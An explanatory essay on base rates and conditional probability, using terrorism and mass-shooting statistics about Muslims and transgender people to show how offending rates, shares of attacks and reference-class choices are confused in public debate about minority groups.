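# Base rates and the fear of violence from religious and minority groups

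## The question and the probabilities it mixes up

A base rate is how common something is in a population, before considering anything about a particular person. Researchers use base rates to estimate how likely members of a religion, an ethnic group or a political movement are to commit violence. These estimates are usually very low because serious violence is rare in almost any large group. People's fear of such groups is often far out of proportion to the estimates, especially after a member commits an attack. Whether that fear is irrational depends partly on the numbers and partly on which number people use to judge the risk. The first mistake in public argument tends to be using the wrong one.

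On 14 December 2025 two gunmen allegedly opened fire on a Chanukah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed at least 15 people. Ta Nea's *Anti-Muslim hate incidents surge after Bondi terror attack, imams warn* (2025) described the attack as inspired by the jihadist organisation Islamic State (ISIS). Muslim leaders across the country immediately condemned the attack, but reports of anti-Muslim incidents still rose. The Nightly's *Australian National Imams Council records almost 200 per cent spike* listed hateful graffiti at an Islamic college in Melbourne and dismembered pigs on Muslim graves. The imams' council put the rise in reports at almost 200%, while the Special Envoy to Combat Islamophobia's *Radical extremist Islamic hatred obscures anti-Muslim hate* (2026) put it at 740% for the first fortnight. Neither figure gives the number of incidents, and the gap between them is a reason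 to treat such percentages with caution.

Suppose a woman in Perth, on the other side of the continent, reads about Bondi and grows uneasy about her neighbor, a 58-year-old Muslim man who has lived quietly next door for six years. She stops letting her son play in the neighbor's yard. What probability would justify her decision?

The most direct reading of her question is the probability that this man will attack somebody in, say, the next year, given everything she knows about him. Nobody knows that probability. She has a headline and some half-remembered statistics about Muslims and terrorism (violence by non-state actors for political, religious or social ends), and most of those statistics measure something else.

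### Four quantities in an invented country

Imagine a country of 100 million people, 2 million of whom belong to a religious minority. In a typical year, four people each carry out a deadly attack alone and kill five people. Two of the four attackers belong to the minority. In everyday talk, people confuse at least four quantities that can be calculated from these facts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
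|---|---|---|
| Offending rate | attackers in the group ÷ members of the group | 2 ÷ 2 million = 1 in a million a year |
| Share of attacks | attackers in the group ÷ all attackers | 2 ÷ 4 = one half |
| Victim risk | people killed by the group's attackers ÷ everyone in the country | 10 ÷ 100 million = 1 in 10 million a year |
| Relative risk | the group's offending rate ÷ everyone else's | 1 in a million ÷ 1 in 49 million = 49 |

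All four figures are correct. A newspaper there could truthfully report that 2% of the population commits half of all deadly attacks, or that members are 49 times as likely to attack as other people. It could also truthfully report that 999,999 out of a million members attack nobody in a given year. Of the four figures, only the offending rate measures how likely a given member is to attack, so it is the relevant one for judging the risk from a neighbor who belongs to the group.

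The relative risk compares him with the neighbour on the other side, but it doesn't show how high either rate is. A writer at Econlib (2013) argued that even if Muslims were much more likely than others to be terrorists, this would be poor grounds for suspicion in a grocery store if both probabilities were tiny fractions of one percent.

A group's share of attacks also misleads because it depends on the group's size. *It depends*, a 2019 paper by Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues, describes an experiment on how people judge such figures, in which Israeli students saw statistics on crime in south Tel Aviv. Of 385 residents who had committed a crime, 208, or 54%, were asylum seekers from Eritrea and Sudan. Asylum seekers also made up 52% of the area's residents (20,000 of 38,461). About 1% of asylum seekers and about 1% of other residents had committed a crime, so the group's majority among offenders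 reflected its size.

Adding more examples does not help either. In Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed a fallacy named by Alyssa Vance. There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer can collect a million true stories of Chinese robbers without showing anything about the Chinese in particular. Alexander demonstrated this with a long run of news stories about criminal cardiologists, a profession he had picked more or less at random. Such stories leave out the denominator, which is the number of people in the group, and the corresponding rate for other people.

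People are bad at estimating the size of minority groups, and *Terrorism and misperceptions* (2026), a study of European data, found that past terror attacks increased their errors about what share of the population is Muslim or immigrant. Yet anyone who overestimates the size of a minority should logically think each member less dangerous, since the same few attackers are spread over more people.

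Victim risk is the relevant number for someone who wonders about her own safety. In the invented country, the risk from attacks by members of the minority is about 1 in 125,000 over an 80-year lifetime. That figure is an average over everyone, but attackers choose targets. The Bondi gunmen fired on a Chanukah celebration, so the risk to Jewish Australians from an attack of that kind is well above the national average, and a Jewish family's estimate of its own risk should start higher than a random family's. That higher estimate still does not measure the chance that any particular Muslim will commit an attack.

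### Turning a probability round

The offending rate and the share of attacks are both conditional probabilities: each gives the probability of one thing given that another is true. In the usual notation, where the bar stands for "given",

P(attacker | member) = 2 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.000001

P(member | attacker) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

Both fractions have the same numerator, the two people who are both members and attackers. The denominator changes from all the members to all the attackers, and because there are 500,000 times as many members as attackers, the second probability is 500,000 times the first. Mistaking one probability for the other is known to statisticians as the transposed conditional. People who make this mistake go from "most attackers are members" to "most members are attackers" or, more commonly, to the milder "a member is quite likely to be an attacker".

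Van Boven and colleagues put the probability that a National Basketball Association player is Black at 0.75, and the probability that a Black man in the United States plays in the association at 0.000023, about 1 in 43,000. Nobody confuses these two probabilities and concludes that a Black stranger is probably a professional athlete, but the same mistake goes unnoticed when the subject is terrorism. President Donald Trump once tweeted that nearly three in four people convicted on terrorism-related charges were foreign-born. In an article summarised in the University of Oregon's *Psychology prof on how Trump uses statistics to mislead*, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Leaf Van Boven replied that the chance that a foreign-born person has engaged in terrorism is nearly zero.

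Trained researchers make the mistake too. *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, a January 2020 letter by Knox and Mummolo, criticized a published study that had concluded that White police officers were no more likely than other officers to shoot minority civilians. The study used data only on fatal shootings. Researchers can use such data to estimate how likely a person shot by police is to be Black, but not how likely a Black person who meets the police is to be shot. The second estimate also requires the number of encounters that ended without a shooting. The study's authors later asked for its retraction and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Prominent Claims that Policing is Not Racially Biased Rest on Flawed Science*, conceded that they should have limited their conclusions to people who had been shot.

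People can know the difference between the two probabilities and still rely on the wrong one. Richard Prosser, a New Zealand politician, accepted that most Muslims are not terrorists and called it "equally undeniable" that most terrorists are Muslims, but still wanted young Muslim men kept off Western airlines. He had both probabilities right but relied on the second. StatsChat's *Conditional probabilities* (2013) called him self-refuting.

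To test how common this confusion is, Van Boven and colleagues showed 576 American adults figures relevant to the Trump administration's ban on travel from several majority-Muslim countries. These included both conditional probabilities: 72% of terrorist immigrants came from Muslim countries, and 0.00004% of immigrants from Muslim countries were terrorists. When asked which figure mattered most, 62% of the ban's supporters chose the first, compared with 8% of its opponents. The same people also considered a ban on assault weapons. Supporters of that ban gave more weight to the fact that four of six mass shooters had owned such a weapon than to the fact that four owners in 12 million had committed a mass shooting. They were mostly Democrats, while supporters of the travel ban were mostly Republicans, so the habit isn't confined to one party.

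The share gives the portion of attacks that would stop if the whole group were absent, so Van Boven and colleagues are a little too quick to treat it as the wrong number for judging such policies. In the invented country, expelling the minority would cut the attacks from four a year to two. It would also expel 999,999 harmless people for every attacker in that year, which only the offending rate shows. A government might want both numbers, but the share doesn't help the woman in Perth, who is judging one man.

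### Bayes's rule

Ignoring the man's faith altogether would be a mistake too, and Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact weight it should have. The rule is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

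The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after considering it, and the likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up when the claim is true as when it is false.

A courtroom example from Futility Closet's *Justice Confused* (2014) illustrates Bayes' rule. A hair from a crime scene in a city of 5 million people matches a suspect. Without the match or any other evidence, the odds that the suspect is the culprit are about 1 to 5 million. The culprit is certain to match, and an innocent person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 2,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 2,500 that the suspect is the culprit.

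Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named two errors in reasoning from a match. The "prosecutor's fallacy" is to conclude that because an innocent person has only one chance in 2,000 of matching, the odds of the suspect's guilt are 1,999 to 1. This is the transposed conditional applied in court. The "defense attorney's fallacy" is to call the match worthless because 2,500 people share it, even though it has narrowed the field from 5 million. In their experiments, undergraduates made the first error more often when the statistic was worded as a conditional probability, and the second more often when it was worded as a percentage.

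The woman in Perth could make either error. If she lived in the invented country, the odds that a resident she knew nothing about was one of this year's four attackers would be about 1 to 25 million. Half of attackers belong to the minority, against 2% of everyone else, so membership has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25. Multiplying the starting odds by 25 gives 1 to a million, which matches the minority's offending rate. (The likelihood ratio is 25 and the relative risk was 49 because the first compares members with the average resident, minority included, and the second compares them with non-members.) His faith is therefore fairly strong evidence, as these things go, but the starting odds are so small that the chance he is one of the attackers is still only one in a million.

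News of an attack changes the chance that her neighbour will commit one less than it seems to. Suppose members of a group of 2 million usually commit two attacks a year, and the attack she reads about is this year's third. The group's annual rate rises by half, from 2 in 2 million to 3 in 2 million, which would matter to a police force. Her neighbour's chance of committing an attack that year rises from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, unless the attack is a sign that many more are coming.

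### Which group the neighbour belongs to

The man next door belongs to more groups than the one considered so far. He is also male, is 58 years old, lives in a certain town and has been a neighbour for six years. Each description puts him in a different reference class, the set of people used to calculate a rate, and each class has its own rate.

If all four attackers in the invented country are men, the rate for men of any faith is 1 in 12.5 million, and the rate for the minority's 1 million males is 1 in 500,000. If both of the minority's attackers were under 35, and it has 300,000 men of that age, their rate is 1 in 150,000, while the rate for its men aged 58 is zero. If her town has 4,000 members of the minority, one of whom attacked somebody in the past eight years, the local rate is 1 in 32,000 a year, about thirty times the minority's national rate.

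Each of these rates is calculated correctly. The narrow classes resemble the neighbour more closely, which is what she wants, but they contain so few cases that one attacker more or less changes the rate greatly. The zero for 58-year-olds isn't credible, and the local figure is based on one person. The broad classes give stable rates but ignore most of what she knows about him. Statisticians have no general rule for choosing a class, and no finite record contains the probability for one individual. In practice, people start with a class large enough to give a stable rate, then adjust for other factors they have good evidence about. His age and six quiet years would both lower the estimate.

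Prejudice can also enter through the choice of class, even when no one misstates a figure. After an attack by a Muslim man, people grow wary of Muslims but seldom of men, although men commit every attack in the invented country. In a mock transcript of a congressional hearing, the economist William Easterly teased his critics by asking why, if they wanted to target Muslims, they didn't target white males, who by his figures make up 80% of serial killers.

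Published estimates of the probability that a Muslim is a terrorist vary widely. In *Congressional Muslim Terrorism Hearings*, Easterly (2011) put it at 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, and the probability that a terrorist is a Muslim at 95.3%. (His page gives 0.0007% in places, but only the larger figure fits his statement that one probability is 13,000 times the other.) A contributor to the Foundation for Economic Education estimated 1 in 5,000 for the United States, using multipliers the writer admitted to making up. Van Boven and colleagues gave their participants a figure for immigrants from Muslim countries that works out at 1 in 2.5 million. The highest of these figures is 500 times the lowest, and they differ in whom they count as a terrorist, over how many years and among which Muslims. Even the highest, which its own author thought too high, implies that 4,999 in 5,000 Muslims are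 not terrorists.

Whether the woman in Perth is being irrational depends on whether the word refers to her belief, her feeling or her action. If she believes that her neighbour has a one in ten chance of being an attacker, and the true figure is near one in a million, her belief is wrong by a factor of 100,000. She might have the figure right and still feel a jolt when his car pulls in. Calling that feeling irrational is a different criticism, because she may not be able to stop it. Whether her action is reasonable depends on what is at stake and the harm the action does, as well as on probability. Van Boven and colleagues make the same point about policies: two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a ban because they weigh its harms differently. Locking her front door harms nobody, but keeping her son out of the neighbour's yard deprives him of a place to play with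 a friend and shows a man who has done nothing that she suspects him.

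## Counting the violent acts and the people in the group

The invented country's offending rates were easy to calculate because the numbers of attackers and group members were given. With real data, researchers have to decide which acts to count, over which years, and who belongs to the group, and they have to estimate the group's size. Careful researchers make different choices, which can change a rate tenfold without any of them making a mistake.

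### Which acts count

The United States had 407 mass shootings in 2025 by one definition and 20 by another. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) takes the larger figure from the Gun Violence Archive, an independent organization that tracks shootings. The smaller figure comes from *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026). The Archive counts any incident in which gunfire hits at least four people besides the shooter, including gang fights and robberies. Schildkraut's team counts attacks in public places with several victims, whom the attacker chose at random or for what they represented, and excludes gang violence and terrorism.

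Requiring a minimum number of deaths reduces the count further. Only three of the 20 attacks killed four or more people. The Violence Prevention Project, a research group at Hamline University in Minnesota, lists 202 mass shootings from 1966 to 2025. Under The Violence Project's *Methodology*, each must involve four deaths by gunfire in a public place with no underlying crime. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018), which uses Schildkraut's definition, listed 518 from 1966 to October 2026. Mother Jones' *US Mass Shootings, 1982–2026* (2012) leaves out attacks since January 2013 with fewer than three deaths. Its editors used a different threshold for earlier cases, so counts from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

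Any definition also gives odd results in borderline cases. On New Year's Day 2025 a man inspired by Islamic State drove into crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people, then shot five more. Schildkraut and colleagues include the attack, although their definition excludes terrorism. They count the five people he shot but none of the 14 dead, because he killed them with his vehicle. Official lists have gaps too. Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* identifies four school attacks that the FBI left out of its 2025 count.

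Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, faced the same choices for terrorism. His *Politically Motivated Killers* (2026) counts only attackers who killed at least one person on US soil from 1975 to 2025, and finds 208. He chose deaths mostly for practical reasons, since they are hard to miss and people rarely dispute how many there were. Injuries are harder to compare because they range from scratches to amputations. Plots are harder still, because it is unclear whether a man whom police stop just before an attack should count the same as one who changes his mind and goes home. He also rejects threats, which prosecutors pursue unevenly, and opinion polls. One researcher asked people who had told pollsters they supported political violence what they'd had in mind, and many described things like court orders or resistance to a dictator.

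Nowrasteh's list counts only killers, so it leaves out a man who shoots ten people, all of whom survive. An offending rate based on the list is therefore too low for someone worried about being shot. Adding arrests and foiled plots would include some of the missing offenders, but those figures depend on where the police look. If the police watch one community five times as closely as another, arrest figures will make it look far more dangerous even if members of both plot equally often. It is probably best to treat the number of killers as a minimum and give a broader count next to it.

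### Deciding why somebody killed

Counting terrorism also requires judging the killer's motive. Nowrasteh calls a killing terrorism if the killer was pursuing a broader political, economic, religious or social goal, and a hate crime if the killer acted out of personal bigotry without such a goal. In practice he relies heavily on whether the killer planned the attack. In 2023 Travis Ikeguchi argued with Lauri Ann Carleton, a California shop owner, about the gay pride flag outside her store, and shot her dead. Nowrasteh leaves out the killing because it grew out of an argument. He also leaves out Joe and Jerry Kane, members of an anti-government movement, because the two police officers they killed had pulled them over. He includes a 2025 attack on a Latter-day Saints meetinghouse in Michigan, in which a man motivated by hatred of Mormons killed four people. Schildkraut and colleagues list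 that attack as an ordinary mass public shooting.

Another analyst could reasonably reverse some of these decisions. Killing a woman over a pride flag looks political to many people. Nowrasteh calls separating terrorism from hate crime the hardest part of the work and a possible source of errors.

He tested a different part more thoroughly. Four people, including Nowrasteh, separately assigned each killer an ideology, such as Islamist, right-wing or left-wing, without discussing the cases. They agreed 95.7% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

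kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

His kappa was about 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies chance agreement of about 30%, since (0.957 − 0.295) ÷ (1 − 0.295) = 0.94.

That is a very good score, but it measures consistency. The four coders worked from similar files, and three of them had ties to Cato, so they could have agreed on the same wrong answer. The test also covers only how they sorted killers by ideology, not the decision about which killings were terrorism.

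In his earlier papers on foreign-born terrorists, Nowrasteh included anyone who might qualify. Readers of those papers wanted to know their risk of being killed, and because he already believed the risk was small, including doubtful cases guarded against his own bias. Readers of the 2026 study mostly wanted to know what share of the killing each ideology was responsible for, and doubtful cases can tilt that result toward one side. People on the internet had already found errors of this kind in his earlier drafts. He now includes only killers whose motives were definitely political. The corrections changed the number of victims by less than 1%.

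So a generous count suits setting an upper limit on a danger, while a strict one suits comparing groups. Calculating both is worthwhile when a group has only a few cases.

### Transgender people and mass shootings

On 27 August 2025 Robin Westman, 23, fired on a school Mass at a Catholic church in Minneapolis and killed two children. In 2020 a judge had approved Westman's name change in a document stating that Westman identified as female. The Fox News host Jesse Watters said that the transgender population was statistically "prone to violence". Sebastian Gorka, the White House's senior director for counterterrorism, said that transgender or gender-confused people had committed seven mass shootings in a couple of years. Donald Trump Jr. said he couldn't name a mass shooting from the past year or two that a transgender person hadn't committed.

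*Few Mass Shooters Have Been Transgender*, an article by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, uses figures from the Gun Violence Archive, which recorded 5,748 mass shootings from January 2013 to 15 September 2025. Mark Bryant, the Archive's founding director, confirmed five transgender shooters in Aberdeen, Maryland (2018), Highlands Ranch, Colorado (2019), Colorado Springs (2022), Nashville (2023) and Minneapolis (2025). That is 0.09% of the incidents. Bryant said the number could be as high as eight if unverified cases were confirmed. FactCheck.org described that as under 0.1%, but eight in 5,748 is 0.14%.

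Tuquero (2025), in *Are trans people ‘statistically’ more prone to commit gun violence?*, checked nine incidents that Fox News and Gorka had offered as evidence. Four of the attackers identified as transgender and one as nonbinary, meaning neither exclusively male nor female. The gender identity of the others was unclear. In one of the nine incidents, the attacker threw a firebomb at Tesla cars, so it wasn't a shooting.

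The count of attackers from a group depends on who is classed as a member, as Westman's case shows. The Archive's director counts Westman as transgender. Schildkraut and colleagues record all 20 of their attackers in 2025 as male, including Westman. Riedman, in *Debunking false claims about school shootings*, reproduces a report that found no public evidence that Westman had consistently identified as transgender. The Violence Prevention Project's definition excludes the attack because two deaths are too few.

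Researchers also need to define the group the same way when counting its attackers and its population. The usual population figure comes from the Williams Institute's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025), which used government health surveys to estimate that 2.8 million Americans aged 13 and over, or 1.0%, identify as transgender. About a third of the adults in that estimate are nonbinary. The Violence Prevention Project counts only the Nashville attacker as transgender and leaves out the nonbinary attacker in Colorado Springs, but its co-founder, James Densley, compared its total with the 1% figure, which includes nonbinary people.

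The US Justice Department uses a third definition. In October 2026 the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ FY 2026 Research on Gender Dysphoria and Violent Crime* (2026) offered $1 million for research and described the existing evidence as "limited". The research is to cover people with diagnosed or self-described gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their sex and gender don't match. Some transgender people don't have it, so a rate from that research wouldn't be directly comparable with one that uses the 2.8 million.

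A count of transgender attackers probably misses some, because people can tell an anonymous survey that they are transgender and tell nobody else. The Archive doesn't track gender identity, according to MEAWW's *Are transgender people more likely to commit mass shootings?* (2026), and many shooters are never caught. The 0.09% figure is certainly too low, because the calculation counts every unknown shooter as not transgender. But the five known transgender shooters would be 1% of 500, so transgender people would reach their population share among shooters of known identity only if investigators knew the identity of fewer than one shooter in eleven. That seems unlikely.

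People also wrongly attribute attacks to members of minority groups. After another mass shooting in Minneapolis, on 2 September 2026, an edited picture of a supposed transgender shooter called Samantha Hyde spread online. Lead Stories' *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* (2026) traced it to a running internet joke. Police sources had named a 35-year-old man, Carlton Johnson.

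**The rate.** The Archive's figures cover 12.7 years, so 2.8 million people lived through about 35.6 million person-years (one person-year is one person for one year). Then

5 ÷ 35.6 million = about 1 in 7 million a year

For comparison, there were about 450 mass shootings a year among roughly 280 million Americans aged 13 and over, or one for every 620,000 people. On this count, a transgender American is about a tenth as likely as the average American to commit a mass shooting.

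The calculation assumes that 2.8 million people identified as transgender throughout the period. If the average was 2 million, the rate is 1 in 5 million. With the full 2.8 million and Bryant's eight possible cases instead of five, it is 1 in 4.4 million.

The end date also matters. People ask for this statistic just after a transgender person has shot somebody, so the period tends to end soon after an attack. If the Archive's count had stopped the day before the Minneapolis attack, it would have included four cases, a rate of 1 in 9 million. On 16 February 2026, a transgender attacker killed two people and wounded three at a school hockey game in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, as Just Security's *No, There Isn’t a Trans Shooter Problem* describes. Extending the count to the end of that month gives at least six cases, or about 1 in 6 million.

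Days earlier, a transgender 18-year-old had carried out a deadly mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Commentators often count that attack with the American ones, but anyone calculating a rate that way also has to include Canada's population.

### What five cases can show

With only five cases, chance matters a great deal. A few accidents of timing, such as a gun that jams, could have made the number three or eight without any change in how dangerous the group was. Statisticians usually handle such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare and independent. If the expected number is λ, then

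P(exactly k events) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The usual 95% interval leaves out values of λ, the expected count, that would make the observed count too unlikely. If λ were 1.62, five or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.67, five or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval for an observed count of five therefore runs from 1.62 to 11.67. Dividing both ends by 35.6 million person-years gives a range from about 1 in 22 million to 1 in 3 million a year.

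The real uncertainty is somewhat wider than the interval, because the formula treats attacks as independent, while some attackers copy others. Just Security links several recent school shootings, including the one in Minneapolis, to online fans of mass killers. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for misidentified or unidentified shooters. Even an error of several hundred percent would leave the rate below one in a million.

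### The case that the rate is high

John Lott, who runs the Crime Prevention Research Center, argues that fact-checkers have this backward. Cramer (2026), in *More Evidence Fact-Checkers Are Statistically Ignorant*, quotes the opening of the center's 20 February 2026 report. The Federalist's *The Real Rate Of Transgender Violence Is Much Worse* makes the argument at greater length.

Lott complains that fact-checkers look at the transgender share of attacks without comparing it to the transgender share of the population. He is right that the comparison is essential, as the south Tel Aviv crime figures showed, but his complaint is unfair to Tuquero, whose article includes it. Tuquero counted seven possible cases among 4,147 shootings since 2018, or 0.17%, and quoted the sociologist Laura Dugan, who compared that figure with the 1% of Americans who are transgender.

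His objection to the Archive's definition is much stronger. Most people who fear a mass shooting picture a stranger who walks into a school or a supermarket to kill as many people as possible. If the Archive's total consists largely of gang fights and robberies, a group whose members rarely join gangs will look peaceful in it, even if they commit massacres unusually often. Lott therefore uses the FBI's "active shooter" cases, which exclude shootings that arise from gang disputes and other crimes, and counts those with at least four murder victims as mass public shootings. He puts the transgender share of these at 5% for 2018 to 2025, about six times their share of the population. He names two attackers, those in Nashville and Colorado Springs.

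If two attackers are 5%, Lott's total must be about 40. If transgender people are 1% of the population and committed such attacks at exactly the average rate, they would be expected to commit 0.4 of the 40, and the Poisson formula gives a 6% chance of two or more. With Lott's preferred population share of 0.76%, the chance is 4%. Researchers conventionally call a result significant below 5%, so whether this one is significant depends on which population figure is used. The 95% interval for transgender people's risk of committing such an attack, relative to the average American's, runs from 0.6 to 18. Two cases are therefore compatible with their being slightly less likely than average to commit such attacks or far more likely.

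Reclassifying a single person would also change the result. If the Colorado Springs attacker doesn't count, one case remains, and chance alone would produce at least one case a third of the time.

Lott's 0.76% is almost certainly wrong. He starts from the 1% figure and adjusts it because transgender shooters tend to be young. But young people are more likely to identify as transgender, so the adjustment should raise the share. By the Williams Institute's figures, about 3% of people aged 13 to 24 identify as transgender, compared with 0.42% of those aged 35 to 64. Three-quarters of transgender people are under 35, so Lott may have taken three-quarters of the 1% without also limiting the rest of the population to people under 35. The share among Americans aged 13 to 34 is about 2%.

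But not all attackers are young. Schildkraut and colleagues give an average age of 35 for the 20 attackers in 2025. Weighting the Institute's figures by those attackers' ages, with some interpolation between age bands, gives a share of roughly 1.3%. At that share, the expected number in Lott's 40 attacks is 0.5, and the chance of two or more is about 10%.

Lott's best evidence is the larger set of active shooter cases, which has no minimum number of deaths. NewsBusters' *Transgender Shooters Commit Disproportionately High Share of Mass Public and Active Shooting* (2026) reports his finding that transgender people committed 2.5 times their population share of these attacks from 2018 to 2024, taking that share as 1%. The FBI's annual reports list roughly 280 incidents for those years, so he must have counted about seven transgender attackers, where 2.8 would be expected. A count that high would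 occur by chance about 2% of the time, or about 7% of the time with the age-weighted share of 1.3%.

At least one of the seven cases is doubtful. The shooter at Lakewood Church in Houston had used male names, but PolitiFact reported that police had identified the shooter as female throughout. Lott calls the case debatable and says that his results remain significant without it. If the 1% figure is right, six cases would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

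His most striking claim is that the transgender share of active shootings was 12 times the transgender share of the population in 2024, up from 2.08 times in 2023. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* lists 24 incidents, down from 48 in 2023, so the two ratios imply one transgender attacker in 2023 and about three in 2024. The ratio rose because there were about two more transgender attackers and about half as many attacks by other people, which NewsBusters presented as a worsening problem.

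Densley made the opposite mistake when he told FactCheck.org that transgender people were underrepresented because only one of 201 attackers was transgender, about half their 1% share of the population. At that share, about two of the 201 would be expected to be transgender, and chance alone would produce one or none about 40% of the time. MEAWW reported that the Violence Project's January 2026 update has 207 attackers, still with one transgender person, and the Project's *Data Access* gives the same total. The list also goes back to 1966, when few people would have told anyone that they were transgender, so the low share for the early decades means very little. Since 2015 the Project has one transgender attacker in 66 shootings, or 1.5%. That is slightly above the population share, but one case is too few to show overrepresentation.

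The table compares these counts. The last column gives the probability that the count would be at least this far from the expected number, in the same direction, if transgender people attacked at the average rate.

| Count | Total | Transgender attackers | Expected at 1% | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive, 2013–2025 | 5,748 | 5 | 57 | practically zero |
| The Violence Project, 1966–2025 | 207 | 1 | 2.1 | 39% |
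| The same, since 2015 | 66 | 1 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Lott, mass public shootings, 2018–2025 | about 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Lott, active shooters, 2018–2024 | about 280 | about 7 | 2.8 | 2% |
| Riedman, school shootings with four or more victims, since 2015 | 48 | 3 | 0.5 | 1% |

The school figures, which look like the strongest evidence of overrepresentation, depend more clearly than any other result in the dispute on matching the population to the attackers. Most school attackers are young. With the 3% share for people aged 13 to 24, the expected number is 1.4, and three or more would happen by chance 18% of the time.

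Transgender people may well be underrepresented in shootings of all kinds and somewhat overrepresented in public massacres. The evidence for underrepresentation is strong unless a huge number of shooters are unidentified. The evidence for overrepresentation is weak, partly because people chose to test this group after seeing the attacks. Anybody who tests 20 harmless groups at the 5% level should expect about one of them to look dangerous by chance.

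Even if the overrepresentation is real, it doesn't show that being transgender makes anyone violent. Lott himself points to suicide as an explanation. He cites a survey in which 10% to 12% of transgender people had attempted suicide in the past year, and most mass public shooters expect to die.

The absolute rate is tiny on every count. Lott counts two transgender mass public shooters in eight years, a yearly rate of 1 in 11 million transgender people, compared with 1 in 56 million for Americans overall. His count of seven active shooters gives a yearly rate of 1 in 2.8 million. Even in 2024, the year with the highest rate in his data, it was about 1 in 930,000. A parent who accepted all of Lott's figures and learned that a teacher was transgender would still have almost no reason to think the teacher was an active shooter.

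### Groups with no recorded attackers

For many groups the count of violent acts is zero, but the true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero in any large group. The rule of three gives an upper limit. If nobody in a group has attacked anyone in *n* person-years, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the Poisson formula. The probability of no events is e^(−λ), and this falls to 5% when λ is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. An expected number above three would therefore have produced at least one attack more than 95% of the time. (The rule is one-sided. The two-sided interval used above for five cases would put 3.7 in place of 3.)

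After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Canadian Press' *No evidence of trans shooter ‘epidemic’ in Canada, U.S* (2026) found no sign that any earlier Canadian mass shooter had identified as transgender or nonbinary. The 2021 census counted about 100,000 transgender and nonbinary people in Canada. Twenty years without an attack would be about 2 million person-years, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the rate was 3 ÷ 2 million, or about 1 in 670,000 a year. Having no earlier cases didn't rule out a rate that high, so one attack was not very surprising. Statistics Canada also doesn't record the gender identity of people accused of gun crimes, so the earlier count of zero may partly reflect missing records.

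The rule of three also works for shares. None of the 20 attackers in Schildkraut's list for 2025 was Asian, but the true share could be as high as about 15% (3 ÷ 20). Asian Americans make up well under a tenth of the population, so the zero doesn't show that they are less likely than others to commit such attacks.

In the invented country, no 58-year-old man in the minority had attacked anybody. With a million males in the minority, 12,500 might be 58, and ten years without an attack would give 125,000 person-years and an upper limit of about 1 in 42,000 a year. This limit is 24 times the minority's overall rate of one in a million only because so few men are that age, so it gives the woman in Perth no reason to think that a 58-year-old man is more dangerous than the rest of the minority.

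## How likely a member of a religious or ethnic group is to commit violence

The woman in Perth is worried about terrorism by a Muslim, and there are enough recorded cases to estimate that risk. Marc Sageman's *Recent Trends in Global neo-Jihadi Terrorism in the West* covers every plot against Western targets in the name of al Qaeda in the decade after the group's attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11). Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, counted a plot only if somebody had taken a concrete step, such as buying material for a weapon. He left out sting operations, in which undercover officers play along with a suspect, because it is unclear whether the suspect would have gone through with it without them.

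He found 63 plots involving about 210 people and calculated a rate of three terrorists per 100 million inhabitants a year. Because the rate is so low, he expects false alarms to far outnumber correct detections in any attempt to identify terrorists. The rate implies a population of about 700 million, which is everyone in the West. Estimating how likely a Muslim neighbour is to be a terrorist requires dividing by the number of Muslims instead.

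The Pew Research Center, in *Europe's Growing Muslim Population* (2017), put the number of Muslims in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland at 19.5 million in 2010. Adding roughly 3.5 million in the United States and Canada and half a million in Australia gives 23.5 million. Then

21 plotters a year ÷ 23.5 million = about 1 in 1.1 million a year

This is about 30 times Sageman's rate and close to the rate in the invented country. It is an average over people of all ages and both sexes, but nearly all the plotters were men, mostly young ones. If they had all been men aged 15 to 39, and such men were a fifth of Western Muslims, the rate for those men would be about 1 in 220,000 a year and the rate for everyone else would be zero. The true figures are less extreme, since one of the successful attackers was a woman, Roshonara Chowdhry, who stabbed a British member of parliament in 2010.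 The rate for 58-year-olds is probably well below the average.

The rate includes people whose plots failed, and only seven of the 63 plots killed or injured a bystander. Including failed plots answers the common objection that the rate is low only because the police are good at stopping attacks. Police work could still lower the rate by deterring people from plotting, which a count of plots can't measure.

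### Terrorist killings in the United States

Nowrasteh's list covers a longer period and every ideology, but only one country. The 208 killers on it murdered 3,577 people from 1975 to 2025. Nowrasteh puts the annual risk of being murdered by such a killer at about 1 in 4 million, compared with 1 in 14,000 for all other homicide. Over an 80-year life, those risks are about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 175.

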